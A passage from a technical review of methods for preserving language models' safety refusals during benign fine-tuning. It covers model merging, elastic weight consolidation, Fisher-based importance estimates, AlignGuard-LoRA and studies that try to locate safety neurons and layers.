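Across all three models, merging lowered ASR on HEx-PHI in 10 of the 12 combinations and raised the task score in 9. Choosing the best of several values of m gave merging some advantage over a single fine-tuned model, but the higher task scores also fit Li and colleagues' finding that staying near the starting weights can reduce overfitting. The safety benefit was much smaller for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where merging after medical training lowered ASR only from 12.4% to 11.1%. That model's ASR was 9.1% before any fine-tuning, and merging back towards θ0 can't be relied on to make a model safer than θ0. Kim and colleagues also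 found that merging improved safety in their own models, with an ASR below 3% when the original weights made up half of the merged model and little change in general performance.

The merged Llama models still complied more often than the aligned one, and choosing m by task score alone can make this much worse. Farn and colleagues also tried SLERP, which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line, though the two paths are almost the same for weights this close together. The SLERP model with the best medical score, 0.579, had an ASR of 24.3%, compared with 4.1% for the straight-line merge that scored 0.574, probably because the SLERP model used a larger m. A developer who has even a small set of harmful test requests can avoid this by measuring refusals at each m before choosing one. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges only selected layers and replaces θ0 with a separately safety-tuned model,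 which again requires safety training data.

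## Elastic weight consolidation: penalising important weights more

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) as a way to train one network on several tasks in turn. Applied to safety, the full loss is

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ0,i)²

where F_i is the importance of weight i for refusals. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that tie the weights to their old values, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more. If every F_i equals 1, the formula is L2-SP again.

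### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

The derivation treats training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. Call the safety data S and the task data T. If the two datasets are independent once the weights are fixed, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | S, T) = log p(T | θ) + log p(θ | S) + constant

The term log p(T | θ) is minus the task loss, summed over the task examples. The term log p(θ | S) is the log of the posterior after safety training, which measures how plausible each setting of the weights is given the safety data. Because this term contains everything the safety data can contribute, a developer with an exact formula for it could fine-tune on the task data alone and get the same result as training on both datasets together.

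No such formula exists for a large network, so EWC uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on its peak. Suppose the peak is at θ0. The slope of log p(θ | S) is zero there, and a second-order expansion gives

log p(θ | S) ≈ constant − ½ · (θ − θ0)ᵀ H (θ − θ0)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of −log p(θ | S) at θ0, with one row and one column for each weight.

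Second derivatives take a lot of computation, so the next step replaces H with the Fisher information matrix F, which needs only first derivatives. F is the average of g gᵀ over safety prompts x and replies y, where the aligned model itself produces each reply and g is the gradient of log π_θ0(y | x). Near a minimum of the loss, F matches the curvature per example, so H ≈ N_S · F for N_S safety examples, ignoring the prior. F also never has negative curvature, so moving away from θ0 can't lower the penalty.

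For 8 billion weights, F would have 6.4 × 10^19 entries. EWC keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight:

F_i = average of (∂ log π_θ0(y | x) / ∂θ_i)²

If L_task is an average over N_T task examples, combining the pieces and dividing by N_T gives the EWC loss with λ = N_S/N_T. Taken literally, the Bayesian argument fixes λ, at 1 for two datasets of equal size. In practice researchers search for λ, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues did, and their values differ widely. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), which uses EWC to protect what a language model learned in pretraining, leaves F unnormalised and tries λ from 1,000 to 40,000. Small choices in the code can account for some of the differences. For example, if a program averages the gradient over a batch of B examples before squaring it, F comes out roughly B times too small near a minimum. Values of λ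 from different implementations therefore can't be compared.

### What the approximations discard

The Laplace approximation keeps only the safety loss's curvature at θ0. If that loss is shaped like a basin, with a flat bottom and steep sides, curvature measured on the flat part does not indicate where the steep part begins.

EWC also assumes that θ0 minimises the safety loss. A chat model's weights come from pretraining, instruction training and preference training, so they need not minimise the loss on a given set of refusals. If the slope of the safety loss at θ0 isn't zero, some small changes would make the model safer, and EWC penalises them as heavily as equal changes in the opposite direction.

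Curvature measured at the start may stay useful. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues report in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2026) that fine-tuned models keep the geometric structure of their loss on harmful content, whichever fine-tuning method is used. Their result supports EWC only indirectly, because they use curvature to repair a model after fine-tuning, by raising its loss on harmful replies while preserving task performance.

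Keeping only the diagonal discards interactions between weights, and this can be a large omission. Suppose the safety loss depends on the sum of n weights:

safety loss = ½ · k · (θ1 + θ2 + … + θn)²

Every diagonal entry is k. If fine-tuning moves all n weights by δ, the true safety loss is ½ · k · n² · δ², but the diagonal approximation gives ½ · k · n · δ², which is too small by a factor of n. If half the weights move up by δ and half move down by δ, the true loss is zero, but the penalty is still ½ · k · n · δ². Fine-tuning moves many weights in a coordinated way, so both errors are plausible in a real model.

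Kirkpatrick and colleagues found signs that their importance estimates were overconfident. They added random noise to the weights of a network that had learned the Atari game Breakout. The score fell even when they restricted the noise to directions with zero estimated importance, where it should have been harmless.

### The two-weight example with importances

In the earlier example, the safety loss was ½ · [10 · θ1² + 0.1 · θ2²], so the correct importances are F = (10, 0.1). Setting the derivatives of the EWC loss to zero gives

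θi = 1/(1 + λ · F_i)

With λ = 1, the weights settle at 0.091 and 0.909. The weight that matters for safety hardly moves, and the other accounts for nearly all the task learning. The table compares this result with the equal penalty, tuned to give the same task loss, and with EWC with the two importances swapped by mistake.

| Importances (F1, F2) | λ | θ1 | θ2 | Task loss | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
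| Equal (1, 1) | 1.825 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0.417 | 0.633 |
| Correct (10, 0.1) | 1 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.417 | 0.083 |
| Swapped (0.1, 10) | 1 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.417 | 4.133 |

Correct importances cut the safety loss to about an eighth without raising the task loss. No other model with the same task loss has a lower safety loss, because the EWC penalty equals the safety loss in this example.

With swapped importances, the safety loss is 6.5 times as large as with an equal penalty, and not much smaller than the 5.05 from standard fine-tuning. A developer who has the importances wrong would do better to penalise all weights equally. The task loss is 0.417 in all three rows, so only a safety test would reveal the mistake.

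The importances don't have to be precise, however. If F2 is set to zero, so that only the first weight is restrained, and λ is adjusted to keep the task loss at 0.417, the safety loss is 0.087. With two weights, any importances in the right order give a lower safety loss than an equal penalty when λ is adjusted to keep the task loss the same.

### Does weighting help in practice?

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on permuted MNIST, a series of tasks in which a network classifies handwritten digits whose pixels have been shuffled, with a different fixed shuffle for each task. Ordinary training on a second task quickly destroyed performance on the first. Penalising changes to all weights equally protected the first task much better but left the network unable to learn the second properly. With EWC, the network learned the second task and retained the first. A replication under the same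 title by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) also found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting on permuted and rotated digits, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

These digit tasks may suit EWC unusually well. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared the Fisher information of two very different shuffles and found that the tasks relied on largely separate weights in the early layers and shared weights near the output. A network with spare weights can learn the new task without changing the important ones. If maths and refusals depend on the same weights, no choice of importance values avoids the conflict between learning one and preserving the other.

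*Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (2026) cites continual learning studies from 2018 and 2022 in which penalising all weights equally worked about as well as weighting the penalty by Fisher information. The paper uses the equal penalty in its own analysis.

The most direct test of EWC on refusals also gave discouraging results. Alssum and colleagues anchored EWC at the weights of their safety-aligned Llama-2-7B. The attack success rate (ASR) was still 44.8% after maths training, and the code score fell from 20.7 to 8.5 after code training. Poor importance estimates could explain why the penalty failed to preserve refusals in one case and prevented the model from learning the task in the other, but so could a badly chosen λ.

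### Measuring importance for refusals

To estimate F for safety, a developer needs harmful requests and replies to them, since harmless requests would show which weights matter for ordinary helpfulness. To also keep the model from refusing too much, the developer could include some harmless requests and estimate importances for both kinds.

The true Fisher information uses replies sampled from the aligned model, while the empirical Fisher uses replies from a dataset, such as refusals that people wrote. The empirical Fisher is easier to compute because it needs no sampling, but it can be misleading. If the aligned model would refuse in different words, the written refusal is improbable under the model and its gradients are large, so the importances partly reflect the difference in wording.

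Both versions of the Fisher information can be close to zero when a model refuses reliably, so the penalty barely protects the weights that produce refusals. Suppose a single score z decides between refusing and complying, and the model refuses with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The gradient of the log-probability with respect to z is 1 − p for a refusal and −p for compliance. The true Fisher information is the average of the squared gradients over the model's own choices, which is p(1 − p). If the dataset contains only refusals, the empirical version is (1 − p)².

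| Probability of refusing | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.999 | 0.000999 | 0.000001 |

The importance of each weight is this number multiplied by the squared effect of the weight on z, so the importance shrinks towards zero as the model becomes more certain. For a given λ, the penalty is therefore weaker when the model is better aligned.

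A larger λ can make up for a general shrinkage of the importances, but it can't correct the balance between prompts. A request that the model refuses 90% of the time counts 90 times as much in the true Fisher as one it refuses 99.9% of the time, and 10,000 times as much in the empirical one. Borderline requests therefore determine the importances. This is reasonable for very small weight changes, which would affect borderline refusals most, but less so for fine-tuning, which can overturn firm refusals too.

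The quadratic approximation at a firm refusal also underestimates how much the loss increases when fine-tuning weakens that refusal. At p = 0.999, z is 6.91. If fine-tuning pushes z down to 0, where the model refuses half the time, the approximation gives an increase in loss of ½ · 0.000999 · 6.91² = 0.024. The actual increase is 0.69, about 29 times as much.

Within a single refusal, an aligned model may be almost certain to open with an apology but unsure how to phrase the rest. The tokens it is unsure about have larger gradients, so a Fisher estimate averaged over whole refusals can give more importance to weights that affect phrasing than to weights that affect the decision to refuse.

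### Memory, compute and LoRA

Estimating F takes one backward pass for each safety example, and the true version also requires generating replies. For a thousand examples, the backward passes take about as much computation as a thousand training steps with a batch size of one. Evaluating the penalty during fine-tuning adds little computation.

Memory is a bigger problem. At 2 bytes per number, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 GB. Full fine-tuning with an equal penalty needs a second copy for θ0, and EWC needs another 16 GB for the importances. EWC therefore uses 32 GB more than ordinary training, or 48 GB more if the importances are stored at 4 bytes each.

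LoRA already keeps the frozen W0 in memory, so θ0 needs no extra memory. The importances are needed only for the matrices that LoRA adapts. For one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in each of 32 layers, that is 537 million numbers, or about 1 GB. But the penalty is a weighted sum of the squared entries of BA, and the trace formula that makes the equal penalty quick to compute under LoRA doesn't work with separate importances. The program has to compute each BA in full, though it can do this one matrix at a time.

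Computing importances for A and B directly would save this work, but it fails at the usual initialisation, where B is zero. The gradient for A is (α/r) · BᵀG, where G is the gradient with respect to the full matrix, so every entry of A gets zero importance. The penalty then restrains only B. Training can reduce the penalty by shrinking B and enlarging A by the same factor, which leaves BA and the model's behaviour unchanged.

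Very uneven importances also make training harder to control. In plain gradient descent with learning rate γ, the penalty subtracts γλF_i times the accumulated change in weight i at each step. If γλF_i exceeds 2, each step overshoots the original value and leaves the weight farther from it than before, so the weight diverges. With γ = 0.00001 and λ = 40,000, this happens for any weight whose importance exceeds 5, so a few extreme values can limit how large λ can be for the whole model.

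### When the safety data is missing

EWC doesn't use the safety data during fine-tuning, but computing F beforehand requires it. In the setting that Alssum and colleagues study, the company that fine-tunes the model on customers' uploaded data also aligned it with its own safety set, so it can compute F. EWC is harder to use for people who download an open model, since they usually lack its safety data.

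*Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) studies how to preserve a model's abilities without its original training data, which it calls the "data oblivious" setting. It mixes synthetic text, generated without any context, into the fine-tuning data. Such text could also be used for a Fisher estimate, but it would probably contain few refusals, so the estimate would mostly reflect which weights matter for general language ability.

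A better substitute for the original refusals is a public collection of harmful requests, answered by the aligned model. The true Fisher requires replies from the model anyway, so the original refusals aren't necessary. However, the developer can't reproduce the range of requests in the original alignment data. If the public collection omits a kind of harm, that harm contributes nothing to F, and the penalty doesn't protect weights that matter only for refusing it. The developer should also test the model on requests that weren't used to estimate F, since a good score on the same requests might not carry over to others.

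*Memory Aware Synapses* (2017) also needs no reference replies, because it measures how sensitive the network's output is to each weight without using a loss. It can therefore compute importances from any inputs that resemble those the model will meet, which for a chat model would again be harmful requests. Using the logits as the output also avoids the factor of 1 − p that makes importances vanish for refusals the model is almost certain to give. However, the method comes from image recognition, and measuring sensitivity across all the logits counts many changes that are irrelevant to refusing.

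The companies that align open models could remove most of the obstacle by publishing the diagonal of F with the weights. The file would be about as large as the model, and they wouldn't have to release the safety examples.

### Several rounds of fine-tuning

Developers sometimes fine-tune the same model on one domain after another, and the damage to its safety can accumulate. *SafeAnchor* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on three domains in sequence with LoRA. The model's safety score fell from 91.4 to 78.3 after the first domain, 61.5 after the second and 43.6 after the third. With SafeAnchor's own method, which protects a subspace of the weights, the final score was 85.2.

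Kirkpatrick and colleagues handle a third task by adding a second quadratic penalty, anchored where the second task ended. The two combine into one. If F_S and F_T are a weight's importances for safety and for the first fine-tuning task, and θ1 is its value after that task, the combined penalty has strength F_S + F_T and pulls the weight towards

(F_S · θ0 + F_T · θ1)/(F_S + F_T)

The penalty still pulls a weight that matters mainly for safety towards its value in the aligned model, but only if the developer keeps the original θ0 and F_S. If the developer recomputed both from the latest model before each round of fine-tuning, the penalty would anchor the model to whatever safety it had left, and the losses could still compound.

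### Coarser measures of importance

Some researchers have replaced the diagonal Fisher with importance estimates that take less compute or are spread more evenly across the weights. *Forget Me Not* (2019) found that importance can be extremely concentrated in a few parameter matrices. In QANet, a network trained to answer questions about a passage, only the last two matrices had substantial average Fisher values, so EWC let nearly all the other weights change freely. The paper rescales the importances within each matrix to run from 0 to 1. This protects some weights in every matrix, and it worked better than ordinary EWC for adapting reading-comprehension models to new domains. However, it also removes any real differences in importance between matrices.

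In *Hybrid Alignment Training for Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) instead gave each block of parameters a single importance value. They addressed a conflict within alignment between training a model to follow instructions and training it on human preferences. Their method splits both datasets into parts, alternates between the two kinds of training, and uses a modified EWC penalty to stop each from undoing the other.

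To avoid the cost of the Fisher, they assume that a block matters for a stage of training if that stage changed it a lot. If C_i is the average squared change of the weights in block i, its importance is

F_i = F_max · e^(C_i) / Σ_j e^(C_j)

With Llama-2-7B on the dialogue validation set, GPT-4 preferred the full method's answers to the reference answers 60.10% of the time, compared with 54.75% without the EWC term. Freezing the important parameters, instead of penalising changes to them, gave a lower win rate in all eight test comparisons, by 0.9 to 7.7 points. Wang and colleagues think freezing leaves too few parameters to learn with.

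Given the formula, importance probably had little to do with this gain, because squared weight changes in fine-tuning are tiny. If no weight moves by more than 0.02, every C_i lies between 0 and 0.0004, and the exponentials differ by at most 0.04%. Unless the code rescales the changes first, every block gets practically the same importance and so the same penalty strength. The improvement would then be evidence for anchoring the weights, and for using a soft penalty instead of freezing, but not for varying the penalty by importance.

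The study also did not test refusals. The closest measure is a human rating for toxicity, where higher scores are better. With reinforcement learning on the 13-billion-parameter model, the hybrid method scored 8.48 and ordinary two-stage training scored 8.87, even though the hybrid method had the better overall rating.

### AlignGuard-LoRA

Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *AlignGuard-LoRA*, apply Fisher information to refusals directly. Instead of a separate importance for each weight, they look for sensitive directions, which are combinations of weights. They estimate an empirical Fisher matrix in blocks, find its eigenvectors, and keep those with the largest eigenvalues, for example enough to cover 80% of the total. Let P be the projection onto these directions. They split the LoRA update ΔW into

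ΔW_A = P · ΔW, which they call alignment-critical

ΔW_T = (I − P) · ΔW, which they treat as task-specific

The loss then adds a penalty λ_A · ‖F^(1/2) ΔW_A‖², a separate and optionally weighted penalty on ΔW_T, and a "collision" term meant to keep the two parts from interfering. Working with directions recovers some of the interactions between weights that a diagonal Fisher ignores.

Das and colleagues built DriftCheck, a set of 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts, to measure the effect. The aligned model refused 91.3% of the harmful prompts. After fine-tuning on summarisation, it refused 71.4% with standard LoRA and 92.3% with AlignGuard-LoRA. AlignGuard-LoRA's average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, was less than 0.4 points below standard LoRA's. Removing the Fisher penalty increased the loss of alignment by about 17%.

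These results are much better than those Alssum and colleagues obtained with ordinary EWC, but there are several reasons to be cautious. The most serious is that Das and colleagues define the Fisher matrix from the gradient of the task loss. Its leading directions are therefore those to which the summarisation loss is most sensitive, which may not be the ones that affect refusals. In the two-weight example, the task loss has the same curvature in both weights, so importances taken from it would be equal and EWC would lose its advantage. In a real model, such a penalty could most strongly restrict the changes that the task most needs.

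Das and colleagues check the connection by pushing the model along individual directions, and report that those with larger eigenvalues cause larger drops in refusals. This is useful evidence, but pushing a model in a very sensitive direction might damage most of what it does. Comparing these directions with ones from a Fisher matrix computed on harmful requests would show whether the method has found anything specific to safety.

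Part of the collision term penalises the squared cosine of the angle between ΔW_A and ΔW_T. This penalty is always zero, because P is an orthogonal projection, so P(I − P) = 0 and the two parts are always at right angles. Yet Das and colleagues report that removing it increased the loss of alignment by 11.4%. Either the code differs from the formula or the increase came from something else, such as variation between runs.

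Das and colleagues also describe the improvement on DriftCheck as a 50% reduction in lost alignment, but a refusal rate of 92.3% is above the starting point and would mean that no alignment was lost. They give the model as "Llama 3 (7B)", a size Meta did not release. They acknowledge that the results are sensitive to the penalty strengths, the number of protected directions and the balance within the collision term, so anyone adopting the method would need a safety test to tune it.

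## Can the parameters that carry safety be found?

A weighted penalty that protects the wrong weights can leave a model less safe than an equal one, as the swapped importances showed. Choosing the right weights would be easiest if refusals depended on a small, fixed part of the model, which researchers call a safety region. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, propose three tests for one:

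- Reliability: changing or constraining the region changes how the model responds to harmful requests.
- Locality: doing so leaves the model's other abilities alone.
- Convergent identifiability: different safety datasets identify the same region.

Earlier studies had mostly checked reliability and locality to some extent, but not whether different datasets agree.

A penalty can rely on a region of parameters only if keeping that region unchanged preserves refusals, whatever fine-tuning does to the other weights. Showing that altering the region alters refusals is not enough, because refusals may also depend on weights outside it.

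### Scoring weights, neurons and layers

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, score single weights. They borrow two scores from pruning, the practice of shrinking a network by deleting weights it can do without. For a weight w, the SNIP score is

average over refusals of |w · ∂L/∂w|

where L is the loss on a refusal of a harmful request. This estimates how much the loss would change if w were zero. The Wanda score is |w| · ‖x‖, where x is the series of inputs that w multiplies while the model writes its refusals. It estimates the effect on the output of w's own layer, and it needs no gradients.

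Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, define a neuron as a single row or column of a weight matrix. They score each neuron on a request by how far the layer's activations shift when the neuron is switched off. A safety neuron is one that scores above a threshold for every harmful request in a set. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes these neurons as active for harmful requests and dormant for harmless ones, but Zhao and colleagues' formula uses only harmful requests, so it could also pick out neurons that the model needs to read any sentence.

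*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead compares each neuron's activation before and after safety training and selects the neurons whose activations changed most.

At a coarser scale, *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* looks for a run of neighbouring layers in the middle of the model that distinguish malicious questions from normal ones. Another method, for LoRA weights, trains a LoRA update that makes the model safer, exaggerates its effect by extrapolation, reduces its rank, and selects the largest 20% of the entries in A and B.

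### Freezing the highest-scoring weights

Wei and colleagues directly tested the strong version of reliability by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on 10, 50 or 100 examples from the harmless Alpaca dataset while freezing the weights that scored highest for safety. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) on 100 harmful requests by keyword matching. The aligned model's ASR was about zero.

| Share of weights frozen | ASR, 10 examples | ASR, 50 examples | ASR, 100 examples |
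|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.2% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing two thirds of the weights prevented more than half of the damage after fine-tuning on 10 examples, but almost none after 100. With only 100 test requests, the second reduction, from 94% to 89%, could be chance, but the first, from 53% to 23%, is too large to be.

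These runs did far more damage than benign fine-tuning usually does. In Qi and colleagues' full Alpaca run, the same model's harmfulness rate was only 16.1%, as judged by GPT-4. Keyword matching probably accounts for some of the gap, and harsher training settings for much of the rest. Freezing might work better in a gentler run, as the results for 10 examples suggest.

### Other routes, or the wrong weights?

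Wei and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism, but they did not trace any such pathway inside the model. The obvious alternative is that the scores identified the wrong weights, so fine-tuning could still change the ones that produce refusals.

Both explanations can be true of the same weight. Suppose again that the model refuses a harmful request with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), but now let z = s − c. The weight s is a learned tendency to refuse harmful requests, and c is a general tendency to answer whatever the user asks. In the aligned model s = 4 and c = 0, so the model refuses 98.2% of the time. The gradient of the refusal loss has the same size for both weights, 0.018. The SNIP scores are

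for s: 4 × 0.018 = 0.072

for c: 0 × 0.018 = 0

A developer who trusts these scores freezes s and lets c change. If training on harmless instructions then raises c to 4, the model refuses only half the time, even though s is unchanged. The score correctly identifies s as the source of the aligned model's refusals, but it doesn't flag c because it measures what a weight contributes now. Wanda doesn't flag c either, since it also multiplies by the weight's current size. Few weights in a real model are exactly zero, but small ones get low scores for the same reason.

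Fisher information squares the gradient without multiplying by the weight, so it would give s and c equal importance, and elastic weight consolidation (EWC) would restrain both. Wei and colleagues' result is therefore stronger evidence against freezing parameters chosen by these two scores than against weighted penalties in general.

The better explanation may depend on how many weights were frozen. When Wei and colleagues froze 10% or 20%, the scores could easily have missed many of the weights that produce refusals. With 67% frozen, the scores would have to be very poor to miss many, yet changes to the remaining third overturned most refusals. That third still contains more than two billion weights, and LoRA weakens refusals while training far fewer parameters, so it seems likely that new routes are easy to find.

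A further run that froze the same number of weights at random would show whether the scores contributed to the improvement after 10 examples, since freezing any weights leaves less of the model free to change. Another run that froze the weights with the largest Fisher information would show whether a better score closes the gap.

### Do different datasets identify the same region?

Li and colleagues took four published approaches and ran each one on ten safety datasets. One of the ten was the dataset from the method's original paper, and in most cases they drew the other nine at random from a large public collection of harmful questions. Each dataset had 128 examples for the single-weight scores, 200 for neurons and 2,000 for LoRA weights. They measured agreement by intersection over union (IoU):

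IoU = (number of weights in all ten regions) / (number of weights in at least one region)

Identical regions give 1, and regions with nothing in common give 0.

They also repeated the comparison after removing from each region every weight that the same method ranked as important for ordinary instructions, based on a version of Alpaca without the safety-related examples. What remains of each region seems to serve only safety. The ranges below cover different models and, for single weights, different cut-offs.

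| What the method selects | IoU | IoU without general-purpose weights |
|---|---|---|
| Single weights, SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Single weights, Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| LoRA weights, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 and 0.45 | 0.08 and 0.09 |
| LoRA weights, Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Layers | not reproduced | not reproduced |

Nine of the ten datasets usually came from one source, and ten independent sources might well have agreed less. Whether the results seemed to converge also depended on the order in which the datasets were added. With Zhao and colleagues' neuron method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the IoU without general-purpose neurons fell by only 3.3% when the last of those nine was added. It fell by 23.7% when Li and colleagues reversed the order and added the original paper's dataset last.

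They also built datasets that each covered one kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. The regions found with SNIP and Wanda overlapped more when the topics were closer in meaning, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. These correlations are based on only ten pairs of topics, so some could be due to chance. For neurons, the correlation was weak, at 0.12 to 0.28.

The very low IoU for LoRA weights on Mistral should be read with caution. Many pairs of LoRA matrices have the same product BA, so two training runs could learn the same change to the model but store it in different entries of A and B, which would lower the IoU.

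The results for layers are mixed. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* locates the safety layers in two stages. The first measures how similar the model's activations are within two kinds of question pair: two harmless questions, or one harmless and one harmful. Both kinds look equally similar in the early layers, then a gap opens in the middle layers and levels off. Li and colleagues found this pattern in all four models they tested, and the choice of harmful dataset barely changed it.

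The second stage sets the exact boundaries by scaling the weights in a candidate range of layers up or down and counting how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Li and colleagues could not reproduce the original counts, whether they identified refusals by keywords or with a GPT-4 judge that agreed closely with a human rater. The original evaluation code was not available, which may partly explain the mismatch. But the boundaries also shifted with the questions. On Llama-2, refusals peaked for ranges ending at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 across the question sets, although a single region should produce one peak.

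It makes sense that the first stage is the stable one, because it finds the layers where the model distinguishes harmful questions from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues found that this ability largely survives benign fine-tuning even when refusals don't. Locating those layers is therefore not enough for a developer to determine which weights a penalty should protect.

### How bad is an overlap of 0.3?

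An IoU of 0.29 sounds like almost no agreement, but with ten regions it is compatible with a good deal. Suppose each region has 100 weights, all ten share c of them, and every other weight belongs to only one region. Then

IoU = c / [c + 10 · (100 − c)]

which is 0.29 when c is 80. If the other weights also overlap in part, c is smaller, but for regions of equal size it can't be below 31. So for Llama-2-7B-chat, where SNIP's top 1% of weights had an IoU of 0.29, the ten datasets agreed on somewhere between 31% and 80% of each region. Ten random selections of 1% would have practically nothing in common.

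A sharp cut-off also exaggerates disagreement between datasets. A weight just inside the top 1% on one dataset and just outside it on another counts as a mismatch, though its two scores are nearly the same. If the scores from two datasets followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, the two top-1% sets would have an IoU of only about 0.37. EWC uses the scores themselves, averaged over all the safety data, so two datasets like these would give it similar penalties. Low overlap is a bigger problem for freezing, which depends on which weights score above the cut-off.

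Even a method that freezes weights can get around disagreement between datasets by freezing every weight that any of the ten datasets selects. At an IoU of 0.29 and a 1% cut-off, that is less than 3% of the weights. Wei and colleagues froze more than three times as many without any visible benefit, so the disagreement is probably not the main obstacle.

The overlap figures also don't show whether the differences matter for behaviour. Several sets of weights might each be enough to produce refusals, so that protecting any one of them would do, or each set might handle different requests, so that the developer has to protect them all. The link between topic and overlap for SNIP and Wanda is weak evidence that different sets handle different requests. Li and colleagues raise another possibility, that other neurons take over the function of a frozen region. They present their results as a test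 of how consistent the methods are, and do not claim to have refuted the safety gains that earlier papers reported.

The study shows that a region found with one dataset shouldn't be treated as the model's safety region. The evidence covers mostly English data and models of up to 13 billion parameters.

### Safety and general ability share weights

The fall in overlap after removing general-purpose weights is the more worrying result for a penalty. For Llama-2-7B-chat, the IoU of the neuron regions fell from 0.62 to 0.16. Before the removal, for every 62 neurons that were in all ten datasets' regions, 38 were in only some. Even if all 38 remained afterward, an IoU of 0.16 means that only about 7 of the 62 did. So roughly 88% or more of the neurons common to every dataset were also important for ordinary instructions. This is unsurprising, because Zhao and colleagues' scoring rule doesn't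 exclude neurons that the model uses for everything.

SNIP shows the same effect, but more weakly. When Li and colleagues removed the top 2% of general-purpose weights, its IoU on Llama-2-7B-chat fell from 0.29 to 0.18. By the same reasoning, that 2% included more than 40% of the weights common to all ten regions.

Safety and usefulness must share some parameters, because a model has to understand requests both to help with them and to recognize the ones it should refuse, such as a request to plan a fraud. Wei and colleagues compared the top 5% of safety weights with the top 5% of general-purpose weights in each layer of Llama-2-7B-chat. The two sets overlapped more in the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, than in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Chen and colleagues found that the neurons most changed by safety training were often also those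 most changed by helpfulness training, while the neurons for reasoning were distinct. The shared neurons had to be activated differently for safety than for helpfulness, and when Chen and colleagues activated them as helpfulness training does, the models became less safe.

This plausibly explains why harmless data damages safety. Training a model to be more helpful moves weights that its refusals also depend on. A penalty on those weights will therefore also hold back some of the learning the developer wants. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) makes this criticism of freezing, saying that it effectively keeps baseline safety but inherently limits the model's ability to adapt. One response is to protect combinations of weights instead of individual ones.

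### The case for safety neurons and layers

Several studies have improved safety by acting on a small part of the model, which would be hard to explain if the part were arbitrary. Zhao and colleagues tested whether separating safety from general ability protects a model during maths training. They first used a small set of refusals to train only the model's safety neurons, either all of them or just those that did not also handle ordinary text. They then fine-tuned each version on GSM8K.

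| | Before maths training | Standard fine-tuning | All safety neurons strengthened first | Only non-shared ones strengthened first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, maths score | 16.8 | 26.5 | 27.2 | 26.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, ASR | 0% | 41% | 38% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, maths score | 43.7 | 63.4 | 61.8 | 63.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, ASR | 36% | 79% | 72% | 41% |

The versions in the last two columns both had extra safety training, so that alone can't explain why one kept so much more of its safety. The choice of neurons mattered, in the direction the shared-weights account predicts, with almost no loss in maths performance. Llama-2 still ended at 26%, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to a shortage of neurons that serve only safety.

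This study strengthened the safety neurons before fine-tuning, which required safety data. It did not freeze them, although Li and colleagues cite it as evidence that freezing safety neurons preserves safety. The experiment supports the idea that location matters, but it provides little evidence on whether freezing those neurons would be enough.

Chen and colleagues have the best evidence that a small set of neurons can be enough to produce safe behaviour. They took models without safety training and, at every token, replaced the activations of 20,000 neurons, between 2.9% and 5.7% of those they considered, with activations from a safety-trained version. In models that already had instruction training, this recovered over 90% of the safety gain. Replacing the same number of random neurons in the same layers had no effect. The improvement carried over to four sets of harmful requests, including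 three from other sources, and they found essentially the same neurons in repeated trials.

This doesn't contradict Wei and colleagues' freezing result, because copying an activation is a much stronger intervention than freezing a weight. The copied activations came from a complete safety-trained model, whereas a frozen neuron still receives altered inputs. Chen and colleagues were also more likely to trace safety to a small part of the model because their safety training only rescaled activations in the feed-forward layers, so everything the model learned from it had to be in those layers.

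That may also help explain why studies disagree over whether safety neurons sit in the feed-forward or the attention layers, a disagreement that *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) points out. Chen and colleagues searched only the feed-forward layers, while Zhao and colleagues searched both and found 77% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety neurons in attention.

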